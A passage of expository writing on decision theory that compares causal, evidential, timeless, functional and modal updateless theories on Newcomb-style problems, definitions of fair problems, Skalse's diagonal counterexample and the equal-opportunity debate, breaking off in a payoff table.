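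Yudkowsky therefore looks at the *mechanism*, the procedure that determines what each agent receives, and defines two classes of problem by what the mechanism may mention:

- In an *action-determined* problem, it mentions nothing about the agent except acts the agent has already performed.
- In a *decision-determined* problem, it mentions nothing about the agent except what the agent chooses in decisions that it faces at some point in the problem, whether or not it has made them yet.

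Either kind of mechanism may include chance events. The vaccine problem belongs to neither class, because its mechanism depends on genes. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism depends on the agent's choice at two steps. At 7 a.m., the predictor puts a million in the opaque box if the agent is the sort that will take only that box. At 8 a.m., the agent receives the contents of the boxes it takes. The second step depends on an act the agent has performed, but the first depends on a choice it hasn't made yet, so the problem is decision-determined and not action-determined.

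Nozick's original version fails even the weaker requirement. Yudkowsky points to a footnote in which Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. So someone who takes one box after thinking it over will probably get a million, while someone who takes it because a coin landed heads will probably get nothing. Yudkowsky drops this clause and assumes that the predictor is equally reliable however the agent decides.

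We could instead keep the clause and list three options: take one box, take both, or toss a coin. The payoff would then depend only on which option the agent picks, because Nozick's predictor penalizes a coin toss whatever the agent's reason for it. The same approach fails for the alphabetical offer. Listing "choose alphabetically" as an option would work only if an agent could pick it for the sake of the $10 and still get paid, which the terms of the offer rule out.

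| Problem | What the payoff depends on, apart from chance | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | the act | yes | yes |
| Newcomb's problem without the coin clause | the act and the predicted choice | no | yes |
| Newcomb's problem with the coin clause | the act, the predicted choice and the method of choosing | no | no |
| Chewing gum | the act and a gene | no | no |
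| The alphabetical offer | the act and the reason for it | no | no |
| A million for anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | a choice in some other problem | no | no |

"Payoff" here means the outcome, not its utility, since two walkers who get equally wet may mind it differently. The last example comes from *Functional Decision Theory* by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), who informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They grant that someone can always design a problem to punish an agent for what it would do in other problems, whatever theory it follows.

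### Why CDT and Gloria each do best on one class

Yudkowsky claims that no agent can systematically do better than a causal agent on action-determined problems. To see why, let f(a) be the outcome, or the lottery over outcomes, that follows act a. The payoff depends on nothing else about the agent, so f is the same for every agent. The mechanism responds to an act only after the agent has performed it, so any difference the act makes to the payoff is an effect of that act. The causal expected utility of a is therefore the expected utility of f(a). A causal agent that knows f picks an act that maximizes this. Every other agent also performs some act a and receives f(a), so no other agent can expect more.

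The argument about Gloria has the same form. In a decision-determined problem, let g(d) be the lottery that agents receive if they choose in way d. Gloria works out the expected utility of g(d) for each d and chooses in the way that maximizes it. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box gives the higher expected utility, so she takes one box. Every agent chooses in some way d, so none can have a higher expected utility than Gloria.

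Some versions of Newcomb's problem are action-determined. Suppose that an agent faces the problem five times in a row, and in each round after the first, the opaque box contains a million dollars if the agent took one box in the round before. The payoff in these later rounds depends only on the agent's choices. Taking one box in the first four rounds costs $4,000 and brings in $4,000,000 later, so CDT recommends it, and then recommends taking both boxes in the fifth round. But if the predictor instead judges what the agent is about to do, it will foresee that the agent will take both boxes in the fifth round and will leave the opaque box empty. The agent then has no reason to take one box in the fourth round, and Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to each earlier round, back to the first.

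Both optimality arguments assume that the agent knows the mechanism. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent called Randy, who can press a brown button for $1,000 or an orange one for $10,000. Unknown to Randy, the orange button also cancels a deposit of $1,000,000 due on Wednesday. He presses it and gets $10,000, while a better-informed agent would have got $1,001,000. Randy would do just as badly if he knew about the deposit but left it out of his deliberations. Yudkowsky thinks causal agents make this mistake in Newcomb's problem, because they know that the prediction depends on the sort of choice they make but ignore this when choosing.

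We can relax the assumption a little. If Gloria is unsure which of several decision-determined mechanisms she faces, and her choice has no bearing on which it is, she can average over them:

expected utility of d = Σ P(m) × expected utility of d under mechanism m.

This doesn't help if one of the possible mechanisms depends on how she reasons, as it may in Agent Simulates Predictor. She also has to be able to calculate g, and a complete description of the mechanism doesn't guarantee that she can. Suppose a 500-digit number is printed on a card, and a player wins $10 by correctly saying whether it has an odd or even number of prime factors. Only the answer affects the payoff, so the problem is action-determined. Yet someone who has the factors written down will do better than Gloria.

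### From Gloria to timeless decision theory

Gloria's rule covers only problems in which nothing about the agent affects the payoff except its choices. This excludes many ordinary decisions. Medical decisions, for example, are usually neither action-determined nor decision-determined, because sicker patients die more often than healthier patients who take the same drug. Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory (TDT) as a general theory. An agent following it is meant to choose as Gloria does on decision-determined problems the agent fully understands, and as CDT recommends on action-determined problems.

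TDT uses causal graphs but adds a variable for the output of the agent's own computation, with arrows to whatever in the world depends on that output. The agent then chooses as if it were fixing the output. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has worked out what this computation will return, so arrows lead from the output to both the act and the prediction. When the agent supposes that the output is "take one box", the prediction changes along with the act, and the agent arrives at Gloria's figures. In the chewing-gum case, no arrow leads from the output to the gene, so the probability of having the gene is the same whichever output the agent supposes, and TDT recommends chewing.

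This gives one reason for both verdicts, which CDT with an exception for Newcomb's problem could not do. But somebody has to decide where the arrows go. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) criticizes TDT's successor, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function returns a value that it doesn't return, and Schwarz says we have no good account of what else would be true in that case. If mathematicians' usual way of reasoning from a false supposition applies, anything follows from it, including that the second box contains a round square. The proof that Gloria is optimal avoids this difficulty by giving her g at the start. A TDT agent has to compute g, so it inherits her optimality only if the theory's arrows are right.

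### Rewards for irrationality

Causal theorists have long had a reply to the argument that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers end up richer. Gibbard and Harper, whom Yudkowsky quotes, say that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. On this view, Newcomb's problem is no better a test of decision theories than a problem in which someone pays people for choosing alphabetically.

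Gibbard and Harper support this with a variant in which people see what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the thousand as well. Of a million people tested, 10,000 found a million dollars, and only 100 of these took the extra thousand. The others explained that they wouldn't be millionaires if they were the sort of person who took it. EDT and CDT both recommend taking the thousand, but the argument from riches implies that people should leave it. Gibbard and Harper find leaving it absurd, so they conclude that something must be wrong with the argument.

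Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor punishes two-boxers, not rational agents. Yudkowsky thinks that leaving the thousand in the variant looks absurd only by the standards of the theories being examined. Anyone who could make a binding commitment beforehand would commit to leaving it.

The predictor rewards one-boxers however they reason. Gibbard and Harper can accept this, because by irrationality they mean the choice itself, which the predictor rewards. So even if Newcomb's problem is fair in Yudkowsky's sense, that doesn't settle whether one-boxers choose rationally.

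A causal theorist could also object that the arrangement is artificial, since decision-making exists to bring about good consequences through acts, and a predictor gives it an extra effect. Yudkowsky answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's car breaks down in the desert, and he promises the only other driver around a large reward for taking him home. He knows that he never does what would be worse for him, and paying would be worse for him once he is home. Because he can't lie convincingly, the driver can tell that he won't pay and leaves him there.

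In Yudkowsky's version, the driver is entirely selfish. The rescue costs $20 in food and petrol and the reward is $100, so the driver gains $80 by rescuing someone who will pay and loses $20 by rescuing someone who won't. The driver has no interest in whether that person is rational, let alone in rewarding irrationality. People constantly judge whether others will keep their word, so the objection that predictors are artificial is much weaker here.

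The driver only needs to be slightly better than chance at reading faces. Suppose rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker, and let *p* be his chance of rescue if he is the sort of person who pays the $100 and *q* his chance if he isn't. Being a payer is worth *p* × $999,900 on average and not being one is worth *q* × $1,000,000, so being a payer is better whenever *q* is less than 0.9999 × *p*. The case is different if the driver relies entirely on the man's reputation, because a reputation comes from past acts, and CDT already gives the man a reason to protect it.

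However, the hitchhiker problem is also awkward for Yudkowsky, because the payoff in a realistic version depends on more than the agent's choices. Some people blush more easily than others, depending on how they reason, and some sincerely believe that they will pay and then don't. Yudkowsky concedes that the realistic version isn't strictly decision-determined, and that Gloria can only call it "not applicable" unless the driver is an ideal predictor. So his most natural example falls outside the class of problems on which he can prove her optimal.

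A causal theorist can also repeat Joyce's point about Rachel, that wishing to be someone who pays doesn't make paying rational. Schwarz adds that agents can do well in such situations without a new decision theory if they have different utilities. He would build a causal agent that cares about other people. In the hitchhiker's case, someone who would mind breaking a promise more than losing $100 will pay under CDT, and the driver can see that. This probably describes well how people trust one another. But Parfit's hitchhiker has no such scruples, and giving him different utilities doesn't settle what he should do with the ones he has.

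### Whether each class was drawn to fit its theory

CDT does best on one class of problems and Gloria on another. This is less suspicious than it looks, because neither class is defined by reference to a theory. Neither is therefore rigged in the way that a description of Ann as a left-handed beekeeper would be. In both classes, the mechanism also treats any two agents the same if they make the same choices.

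The better reason for suspicion is that optimality arguments are so easy to make. For any feature of agents, an agent that always has whichever version of it pays best will be optimal on the problems in which payoffs depend only on that feature. If the feature is eye colour, the optimal agent changes its eye colour to suit each problem. The argument about Gloria shows that she does best on her class of problems, but it can't show that this class is the right one for judging decision theories.

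Gloria's class has the advantage that every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since any mechanism that depends on what an agent did can be redescribed as depending on what sort of choice the agent makes. Gloria therefore matches CDT wherever CDT does best, and beats it on some other problems. But by the same reasoning, an agent that could also collect the $10 for alphabetising would be better still. Gloria's defenders have to explain why we should widen the class to include predicted choices but no further.

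In a decision-determined problem, an agent can work out which choice pays best and then make it, losing nothing for having calculated. Yudkowsky notes that an expected utility maximiser can succeed even on problems designed to suit alphabetisers, if it knows enough and the payoff doesn't depend on the algorithm. In the alphabetical offer, however, an agent that works out that alphabetising pays has already lost the $10, and a problem that penalises thinking about consequences can hardly test how well agents do it.

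This is a good reason to leave out the alphabetical offer, but causal theorists want to exclude more problems. They regard an agent's disposition as a fixed fact about it, like a gene, by the time it stands in front of the boxes. Everyone already treats some facts about agents this way; nobody blames people with the throat-abscess gene for doing worse than people without it. So before we can call a problem fair, we have to decide which facts about an agent belong to its situation and which belong to its choice. Newcomb's problem rewards agents for choosing well if their disposition is part of their choice, but for something like good genes if it is part of their situation. The definitions don't settle this question, which is the old disagreement about Newcomb's problem in another form.

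There is also some evidence that the class has changed to suit the theories. In Gibbard and Harper's variant, the prediction concerns what someone would do on seeing a million dollars. People who would take the extra thousand usually don't see the million, so they don't face that decision, and the variant isn't decision-determined under the 2010 definition. By 2017, *Fair problem class* allowed payoffs to depend on agents' "choices and policies", which covers what they would do after observations they never make. The change isn't arbitrary, since the wider class still excludes the alphabetical offer, but it added problems that proponents say newer theories handle better than CDT.

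### Formal definitions of a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares think a general-purpose theory might match or beat all its rivals on fair problems, but only if somebody can define fairness satisfactorily. They say nobody has yet, partly because some games reward agents for acting differently from a copy of an agent that follows one particular theory.

When only one agent is involved, a definition is fairly easy to write down. In the logic of provability, which deals with what a formal system can prove, a problem P is fair if the following is provable for any agents *a* and *b*:

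(*a* ↔ *b*) → (P(*a*) ↔ P(*b*)).

Here *a* and *b* are the agents' actions and P(*a*) and P(*b*) are their outcomes, so the formula means that agents who act alike get the same outcome. Newcomb's problem satisfies it because the program that fills the boxes can query the agent's program only for its choice.

Other agents can make a problem unfair even when its payoffs depend only on acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing ("defecting") is better for each of them whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual silence ("cooperating") to mutual confession. The prison terms depend only on what the two prisoners do, but if the other prisoner reacts to the colour of your eyes,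 your eye colour can affect your payoff, so the problem you face isn't fair.

Problems in which the payoff depends on how you would behave in some other game are harder to classify. PrudentBot is a program that cooperates with you if it can work out that you will cooperate with it and that you would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. It checks the second condition so that it can exploit players who cooperate with everyone. Yudkowsky's definition excludes this problem, since you aren't playing against DefectBot. Yet PrudentBot responds only to your choices, and nothing about the game with DefectBot seems unfair.

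If we allow PrudentBot, we also have to deal with MetaBlueEyedBot. Suppose BlueEyedBot tries to cooperate only with blue-eyed players. MetaBlueEyedBot ignores eye colour and tries to cooperate only with players who would predictably cooperate with BlueEyedBot. Blue-eyed players have a reason to do that, because BlueEyedBot may cooperate in return. Brown-eyed players don't, because BlueEyedBot will defect against them whatever they do. They could get MetaBlueEyedBot to cooperate by cooperating with BlueEyedBot anyway, but then they would serve ten years instead of five each time they met BlueEyedBot. MetaBlueEyedBot therefore discriminates by eye colour even though it responds only to players' choices.

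One proposed definition tries to exclude it in three steps:

1. A *fair environment* is a function, possibly involving chance, from everyone's acts to everyone's payoffs.
2. A *fair agent* chooses only on the basis of the probabilities it gives to what a finite group of agents would do in fair environments. Any agents in this group who aren't part of the original problem must be fair themselves.
3. A *fair problem* is a fair environment with one designated player, in which all the other players are fair agents.

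BlueEyedBot isn't a fair agent, because it responds to eye colour. MetaBlueEyedBot isn't fair either, because it considers what others would do with BlueEyedBot, an unfair agent from outside the problem. PrudentBot is fair even though it considers what its opponent would do with DefectBot, because DefectBot ignores everything about its opponent and is therefore fair itself.

This definition has several acknowledged gaps. It is circular because it defines a fair agent in terms of fair agents. Ranking agents by complexity, and letting each refer only to outside agents of lower rank, would remove the circularity but might exclude agents that are interesting and well defined. The definition also assumes that agents who predict one another always settle on a single consistent set of choices, which may be false.

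The definition's worst gap is that it doesn't require the agent's probabilities to be reasonable. Somebody could build BlueEyedBot's prejudice into its beliefs, so that it is certain, whatever the evidence, that brown-eyed players will defect. It would then choose only on the basis of its probabilities, as a fair agent should. To exclude it, we would need a standard of reasonable belief, much as Broome's remedy for Maurice's holidays needed a standard of reasonable preference. The author also isn't sure that the definition excludes every version of MetaBlueEyedBot.

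Some critics have asked whether a game against an agent who follows a theory like FDT is itself a fair problem. Suppose two players can share $10 if the second accepts the first player's demand, and otherwise get nothing. An FDT agent in the second position may accept a demand for $9 from a rock with "$9" painted on it, because refusing won't influence the rock. It may refuse the same demand from a person who made it because she expected the agent to give in. The rock gets $9 and the person gets nothing for the same demand, so the game isn't fair to whoever plays against the agent. The critics find it odd to call a theory the best one for fair problems if a game against its own followers isn't one. Defenders reply that nobody can profit by sending a rock, because the agent would refuse a rock sent for this purpose. That may remove the incentive to send rocks, but the payoff still depends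 on how the demand came about.

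## Why no theory does best in every situation

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares hope for a theory that matches or beats all its rivals on fair problems. Skalse's *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) gives a method for constructing, for any decision theory, a problem where followers of some other theory do better. If these problems are fair, no theory can do what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

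### A box whose contents depend on a theory

Call the theory XDT. An agent faces two boxes and may take either one, but not both. The transparent box contains $1,000. Whoever prepared the opaque box first worked out what XDT permits in this very problem, then left the box empty if XDT permits taking it and put $2,000 in it otherwise. The agent knows all this. Skalse calls the problem DP(XDT), and assumes that XDT permits at least one act in it. That leaves three cases:

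- XDT permits only the transparent box. The opaque box then contains $2,000, so a follower of XDT gets $1,000 and anyone who takes the other box gets $2,000.
- XDT permits only the opaque box, which is therefore empty. A follower of XDT gets nothing and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- XDT permits either box. The opaque box is again empty. A follower who takes the transparent box with probability *p* expects *p* × $1,000, while someone whose theory requires the transparent box is sure of $1,000.

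The last case includes theories that permit only some ways of randomising. If XDT permits only taking the opaque box with a probability of 0.3 or 0.5, its followers expect $700 or $500 respectively. If it also permits taking the transparent box for certain, a follower who happens to do so does as well as anyone, but following XDT still doesn't guarantee the best result. (Skalse describes this follower as finding $2,000 in the opaque box, but by his own rule that box is empty whenever XDT permits taking it.)

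In DP(XDT), the contents are the same for everyone who plays, and the payoff depends only on which box the agent takes, so the problem is action-determined. Whoever prepares the box only has to work out what XDT permits, which XDT's followers must also be able to do, and doesn't need to inspect the agent or predict its choice. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's initial probabilities, the preparer can take those into account too.

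A theory could avoid this result by sometimes permitting no act at all. Jeffrey's *ratificationism*, for example, permits only acts that still look best to an agent who has decided on them, and in some problems no act does. Skalse doesn't count such a theory as satisfactory.

Let *q* be a CDT agent's probability that the opaque box contains $2,000, and suppose that whoever prepared the box knew *q*. If *q* is at least one half, CDT permits taking the box, so the recipe leaves it empty. If *q* is below one half, CDT permits only the transparent box, so the recipe puts $2,000 in the opaque one. A CDT agent therefore can't be both certain and right about what is in the opaque box, although followers of other theories can.

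### Why another clause doesn't help

Someone could revise XDT to say "follow XDT, except in DP(XDT), where you should take the better box". This revision, XDT+, does as well as possible in DP(XDT), because the contents there depend on XDT and not on XDT+. But the recipe also produces DP(XDT+), in which the contents depend on XDT+, and the three cases recur. Adding another clause gives XDT++, which faces DP(XDT++). Adding infinitely many clauses at once doesn't help, because the result is still a theory and the recipe applies to it too. The clauses for Newcomb's problem, thousand-dollar bills and buttons didn't create new problems in this way.

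The figures below show how much followers of three simple theories earn in the problems built from those theories. Followers of the third theory toss a coin, so its figures are averages.

| | DP(always transparent) | DP(always opaque) | DP(either box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always transparent | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Always opaque | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Either box | $1,500 | $500 | $500 |

Each theory earns less in the column named after it than some other theory does. We could add more theories, each with its own row and column. A theory that did best everywhere would also have a row and a column, and it would earn less than some other theory in its own column. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal* argument because these shortfalls lie along the table's diagonal.

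The table of best acts, T, was reliable only where payoffs don't depend on its entries, but the payoffs in DP(T) do. If T lists the opaque box for DP(T), that box is empty and the entry is wrong. If T lists the transparent box, the opaque box contains $2,000 and the entry is also wrong. So T can't be right in every situation if it has to cover DP(T).

### Two earlier problems for timeless decision theory

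In 2012, the LessWrong user drnickbone described two similar cases in *Problematic Problems for TDT*. In both, a truthful predictor called Omega has already simulated an agent that follows timeless decision theory (TDT) and faces the same problem.

The first case has the usual two boxes, with $1,000 in the visible one. Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took that box alone, and nothing if it took both. A TDT agent knows that the simulation reasons exactly as it does, so it takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent can work out that the simulation took one box, so it takes both and gets $1,001,000. If the visible box contained nearly $1,000,000, a CDT agent would get almost twice as much as a TDT agent.

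In the second case, there are ten numbered boxes, and the agent may take one. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the box that the simulated agent was least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered such box if there was a tie. A TDT agent's chance of getting the money equals the smallest of its ten probabilities, which can't be more than 10%. The agent therefore picks each box with equal probability, so the money is in box 1 and the agent has a 10% chance of finding it. Anyone who doesn't follow TDT can work this out and take box 1, which is certain to contain the money. With a thousand boxes, a TDT agent's chance would be 0.1%.

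Drnickbone contrasts these cases with a plainly unfair one, in which Omega checks the player's theory and leaves the opaque box empty for TDT agents. The two cases above seem at least as fair as Newcomb's problem, because Omega doesn't examine the player in either.

Some people in the discussion replied that the TDT agent lacks information that other agents have. The others know that they aren't Omega's simulation, but the TDT agent can't tell whether it is, since the simulation would have exactly the same thoughts. The agent lacks this information because of the theory it follows, not because of any choice it makes, and the usual definition of fairness doesn't account for that.

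Perhaps a TDT agent could tell itself apart from the simulation. Suppose two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, are identical except for a comment in the code that gives their name. Omega announces that it simulated Alice. Alice has to take one box, but Bob knows he wasn't simulated, so he takes both and gets $1,001,000. Alice and Bob can still cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each sees a copy of itself with a different name. But the name doesn't help Bob if Omega simulates him instead, or if Omega keeps the code secret and says only that it simulated some TDT agent.

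A variant gives both theories the same chance of having been simulated. Omega tosses a coin and simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads or a TDT agent if it lands tails. The CDT simulation takes both boxes and the TDT simulation takes one, so the opaque box is full half the time. CDT agents get $1,000 or $1,001,000 with equal probability, which averages $501,000, while TDT agents average $500,000. (The comment that describes this variant miscalculates CDT's average as $500,500.) The table shows the average payoff for followers of one theory, depending on what each of the two theories recommends.

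| | The other theory takes one box | The other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| This theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| This theory takes both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

A theory's followers earn $499,000 more if it recommends taking one box, whatever the other theory recommends. TDT therefore does as well as it can, and would do far worse if it copied CDT. CDT's followers earn $1,000 more than TDT's only because TDT's followers take one box. So a theory can do as well as possible in a problem and still earn less than a rival. Anyone looking for the best theory has to decide whether to compare a theory's earnings with its rivals' or with what it would have earned by recommending something else.

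One comment extends the ten-box case to any theory, as Skalse later did with his two boxes, and compares the result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some true sentence unproved. Adding that sentence as a new axiom still leaves another true sentence unproved.

The analogy helps explain why an agent can't get around the recipe just by reasoning about it. Imagine an algorithm that, when faced with DP(T), runs T, checks what T permits and takes the better box. This works for any theory that always reaches an answer. But in the problem built from the algorithm itself, it would have to run a copy of itself, which would have to run another copy, and so on, so it would never choose. Another comment suggests that an agent could escape if it had a device that Omega lacked, one that can determine whether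 any given program will ever finish, which no ordinary computer can do.

Omega could also simulate the player and put $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulation didn't take. Every predictable agent would then get nothing, so this game wouldn't favour one theory over another, unlike the problems above, which single out one theory.

### "Evil" problems and an optimality result

These arguments leave open what counts as a theory, and whether "what XDT permits in this very problem" always makes sense. The logic of provability settles both questions for one kind of theory. A decision problem may run the agent's program to see what it does. The agent can't also run the problem, because the two programs would then call each other forever, so it can only use facts about what is provable. Outcomes may therefore appear in a theory only inside a □, where □φ means that φ is provable in Peano arithmetic,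 the usual axioms of arithmetic. A theorem about formulas that refer to themselves then guarantees that each theory yields exactly one act in each problem.

For any such theory T, the "evil" problem works like this:

1. Find out what T does in this same problem.
2. If the agent does the same, give it the second-best outcome.
3. If it does anything else, give it the best outcome.

Agents who act alike provably get the same outcome, so the problem is fair by the formal definition for a single agent. T gets the second-best outcome, while a trivial theory that always performs some other act gets the best. So no theory of this kind is optimal on every fair problem.

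However, for every provably fair problem, we can add a true axiom that lets *modal UDT*, a version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), get the best outcome available to any agent. Modal UDT considers the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, goes through the available acts. It performs the first act for which "if I do this, I get that outcome" is provable, or a default act if there isn't one.

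In a fair problem, each act *i* leads to a definite outcome f(*i*), even if f is hard to work out. The new axiom used in the proof states what f is. Modal UDT can then prove that a certain act leads to the best available outcome. It would fail to get that outcome only if it first proved that some act leads to a better one. But it would then perform that act and, since its axioms are true, get the better outcome, which contradicts the assumption that no better outcome was available.

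The version of modal UDT with the right axiom can handle even the original's evil problem, because it can determine which act gets the best outcome and so act differently from the original. But this version is a new theory with its own evil problem, just as XDT+ was. For every fair problem, some version of modal UDT does best, but no version does best on all of them, so modal UDT is general only in the case-by-case reading.

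*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* explains that the optimality result doesn't require an axiom giving the outcome of every act. Such an axiom would be like an answer key, and relying on it would make the result less interesting. A strong enough axiom about consistency works instead. The weakest of these is that Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction. The next is that it still contains none after we add the weakest, and so on. For each problem, an axiom far enough along this sequence is sufficient, but no single axiom is strong enough for all problems.

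In evil problems, modal UDT does worse than its rival because it faces a mathematical question that is slightly too hard for it. It would do as well as the rival if somebody told it the answer, so the failure seems to come from limits on what it can compute rather than from poor judgement. Modal UDT is still not optimal, because an agent that has been given the answer faces a different problem, and the rival does better in the original one.

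The positive result also depends heavily on the formal definition of fairness. If payoffs depend on what a predictor can *prove* about the agent, modal UDT can do worse than an agent that always performs the same act.

### Whether the agents face the same problem

A defender of XDT could deny that its followers and their richer rivals were in the same situation. Skalse thinks this reply may work, but that it needs an account of when two situations are the same. He distinguishes three kinds of equivalence:

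- Situations are *physically* equivalent if they have the same states and acts, the acts have the same consequences, and corresponding outcomes have the same utilities.
- They are *experientially* equivalent if the agents observe the same things before deciding.
- They are *epistemically* equivalent if the agents give the same probability to every proposition when they decide.

Suppose YDT is a theory that does better than XDT in DP(XDT). We can then compare followers of these theories with causal and evidential agents in Newcomb's problem.

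| | XDT and YDT in DP(XDT) | CDT and EDT in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | yes, including the contents of the box | same rules and possible states, but usually different contents |
| Experiential | yes | yes |
| Epistemic | no, if the agents know which theory they follow | no, if the agents can predict their own choices |

If agents must be epistemically equivalent to face the same problem, DP(XDT) doesn't show that YDT beats XDT at the same problem. But Skalse points out that this standard also rules out comparing causal and evidential agents in Newcomb's problem, unless the agents can't predict their own choices. An evidential agent who expects to take one box will think the million is probably there, while a causal agent who expects to take both will think it probably isn't. Anyone who uses this standard to defend a theory against Skalse's recipe can't also argue that one-boxing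 is rational because self-aware one-boxers end up richer.

The standard is also too strict as it stands. Someone who has decided to take an umbrella and someone who has decided to leave it at home give different probabilities to "I will take an umbrella", so they aren't epistemically equivalent. We could loosen the standard by comparing only the probabilities of states *given* each available act. Causal and evidential agents in Newcomb's problem can then be equivalent, since they can agree that the million is 90% likely to be there if they take one box and 10% likely if they take both. But suppose that XDT permits only the transparent box in DP(XDT). A follower of YDT is sure of finding $2,000 in the opaque box. A follower of XDT may think that if they took the opaque box, XDT would have to permit taking it, and so the box would be empty. The two followers would then differ even by the looser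 standard.

This lets evidential theorists set Skalse's problem aside and still cite the winnings of one-boxers. Causal theorists have little reason to accept it, since they don't evaluate acts by the probabilities of states given those acts.

Skalse considers another reply, that XDT could be right to recommend the transparent box even though YDT earns more, just as declining a lottery ticket can be rational even if the ticket turns out to win. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent in DP(XDT) has information that logically implies what is in the box. Still, XDT's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and nothing if it recommends the opaque box. But YDT's followers don't seem to be wrong when they take the opaque box and get $2,000, so what is rational would depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the agents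 face different problems after all.

### Envying someone's options

Causal theorists also have an older objection to comparing winnings. Joyce argues that Rachel envies Irene's options and not her choice. The psychologist had deposited nothing for Rachel, so she could get either $1,000 or nothing, while Irene could have had $1,001,000 and took $1,000,000.

This defence doesn't help XDT. As Skalse points out, everyone who faces DP(XDT) has the same two boxes with the same contents, so nobody else has better options than XDT's followers.

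In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) argues that some causal theorists can't use Joyce's defence even in Newcomb's problem. In examples that go back to Harry Frankfurt, somebody is ready to force a person to perform an act but never has to, because the person chooses it anyway. Advocates of these examples typically say the person had no opportunity to do otherwise. According to Ahmed, anyone who agrees can't also say that two-boxers never had an opportunity to get more than $1,000.

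In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for a fair way to compare winnings through a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. They imagine facing Newcomb's problem many times with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. The opaque box contains a million dollars in 90% of the rounds that one-boxers face and 10% of the rounds that two-boxers face.

| Average winnings | In the rounds one-boxers face | In the rounds two-boxers face |
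|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares her earnings of $900,000 with Chloe's $101,000. Chloe says this is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. Chloe instead compares figures within a column, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in each.

Chloe's method has a problem in another game, where a predictor that is right 80% of the time hides $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player *not* to choose. People who choose the black door win $20 on average, but would have won $80 in the same rounds by choosing the white one. The reverse is true of people who choose white. If a choice is irrational whenever the alternative would have earned more in the same rounds, choosing either door is irrational. Chloe then proposes judging strategies, including ones that choose at random, so equalising people's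 opportunities itself requires a good deal of theory.

### A case with equal opportunities

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports Joyce's point with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. Blue-eyed people who take one box end up much richer than green-eyed people who take both, but nobody thinks they choose better. Wells suggests that if Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they have the right kind of brain. One-boxers can object that people don't choose eye colours, whereas the scan is supposed to reveal a choice.

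He then describes a problem in which he thinks causal and evidential agents have the same opportunities and evidential agents still end up poorer. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or, absurdly, buy it for $3,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts which it will do and sets a light:

- If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free, the light is on.
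- If the box contains the invoice and the predictor expects the agent to buy it, the light is off.
- Otherwise, the predictor tosses another coin to set the light.

The agent may look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is never wrong, the evidential expected values after looking are as follows.

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
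| Light off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, buying the box is a sure sign that it contains the cheque, while taking it for free leaves a one-third chance of the invoice. When the light is off, buying the box leaves a one-third chance of the cheque, while taking it for free is a sure sign of the invoice. EDT therefore recommends buying the box in both cases.

An evidential agent who foresees this will expect to lose $2,000 if it looks. It therefore pays the fee, because the light then provides no evidence, and it takes the box for free and loses only $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks, takes the box for free in either case, and gains $1,000 on average. Both agents find the cheque half the time, so the causal agent's advantage doesn't come from being offered better boxes. Lewis had looked for a case that turned the argument from riches against evidential theorists and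 concluded that there was none.

Evidential agents wouldn't lose money if they could commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that causal agents can't commit either, so the inability to commit doesn't explain why causal agents do better.

Arif Ahmed answers Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He denies that Wells has presented a single decision problem in which evidential agents do worse than causal agents with the same opportunities. Ahmed finds four possible problems in Wells's example and argues that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each. He also offers a case in which causal agents do worse than evidential agents with the same opportunities.

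In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) reads Ahmed as objecting that the agents have different evidence when they decide whether to look, since the evidential agent knows it will buy the box after looking and the causal agent knows it won't. Weatherson answers that agents' beliefs also differ in Newcomb's problem, so this objection would undermine the argument for one-boxing too. But evidential theorists can use the narrower standard, because causal and evidential agents in Newcomb's problem can agree about how likely the million is given each act, whereas Wells's agents disagree about what will follow if they look.

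Weatherson also has an example of his own. A chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and signals "up" or "down". A demon that can't see the coin then guesses how it landed. The demon has already predicted, almost infallibly, what the chooser would signal after heads and after tails. The chooser's payoffs are:

| Coin | Signal | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | up | 40 | 400 |
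| Heads | down | 0 | 0 |
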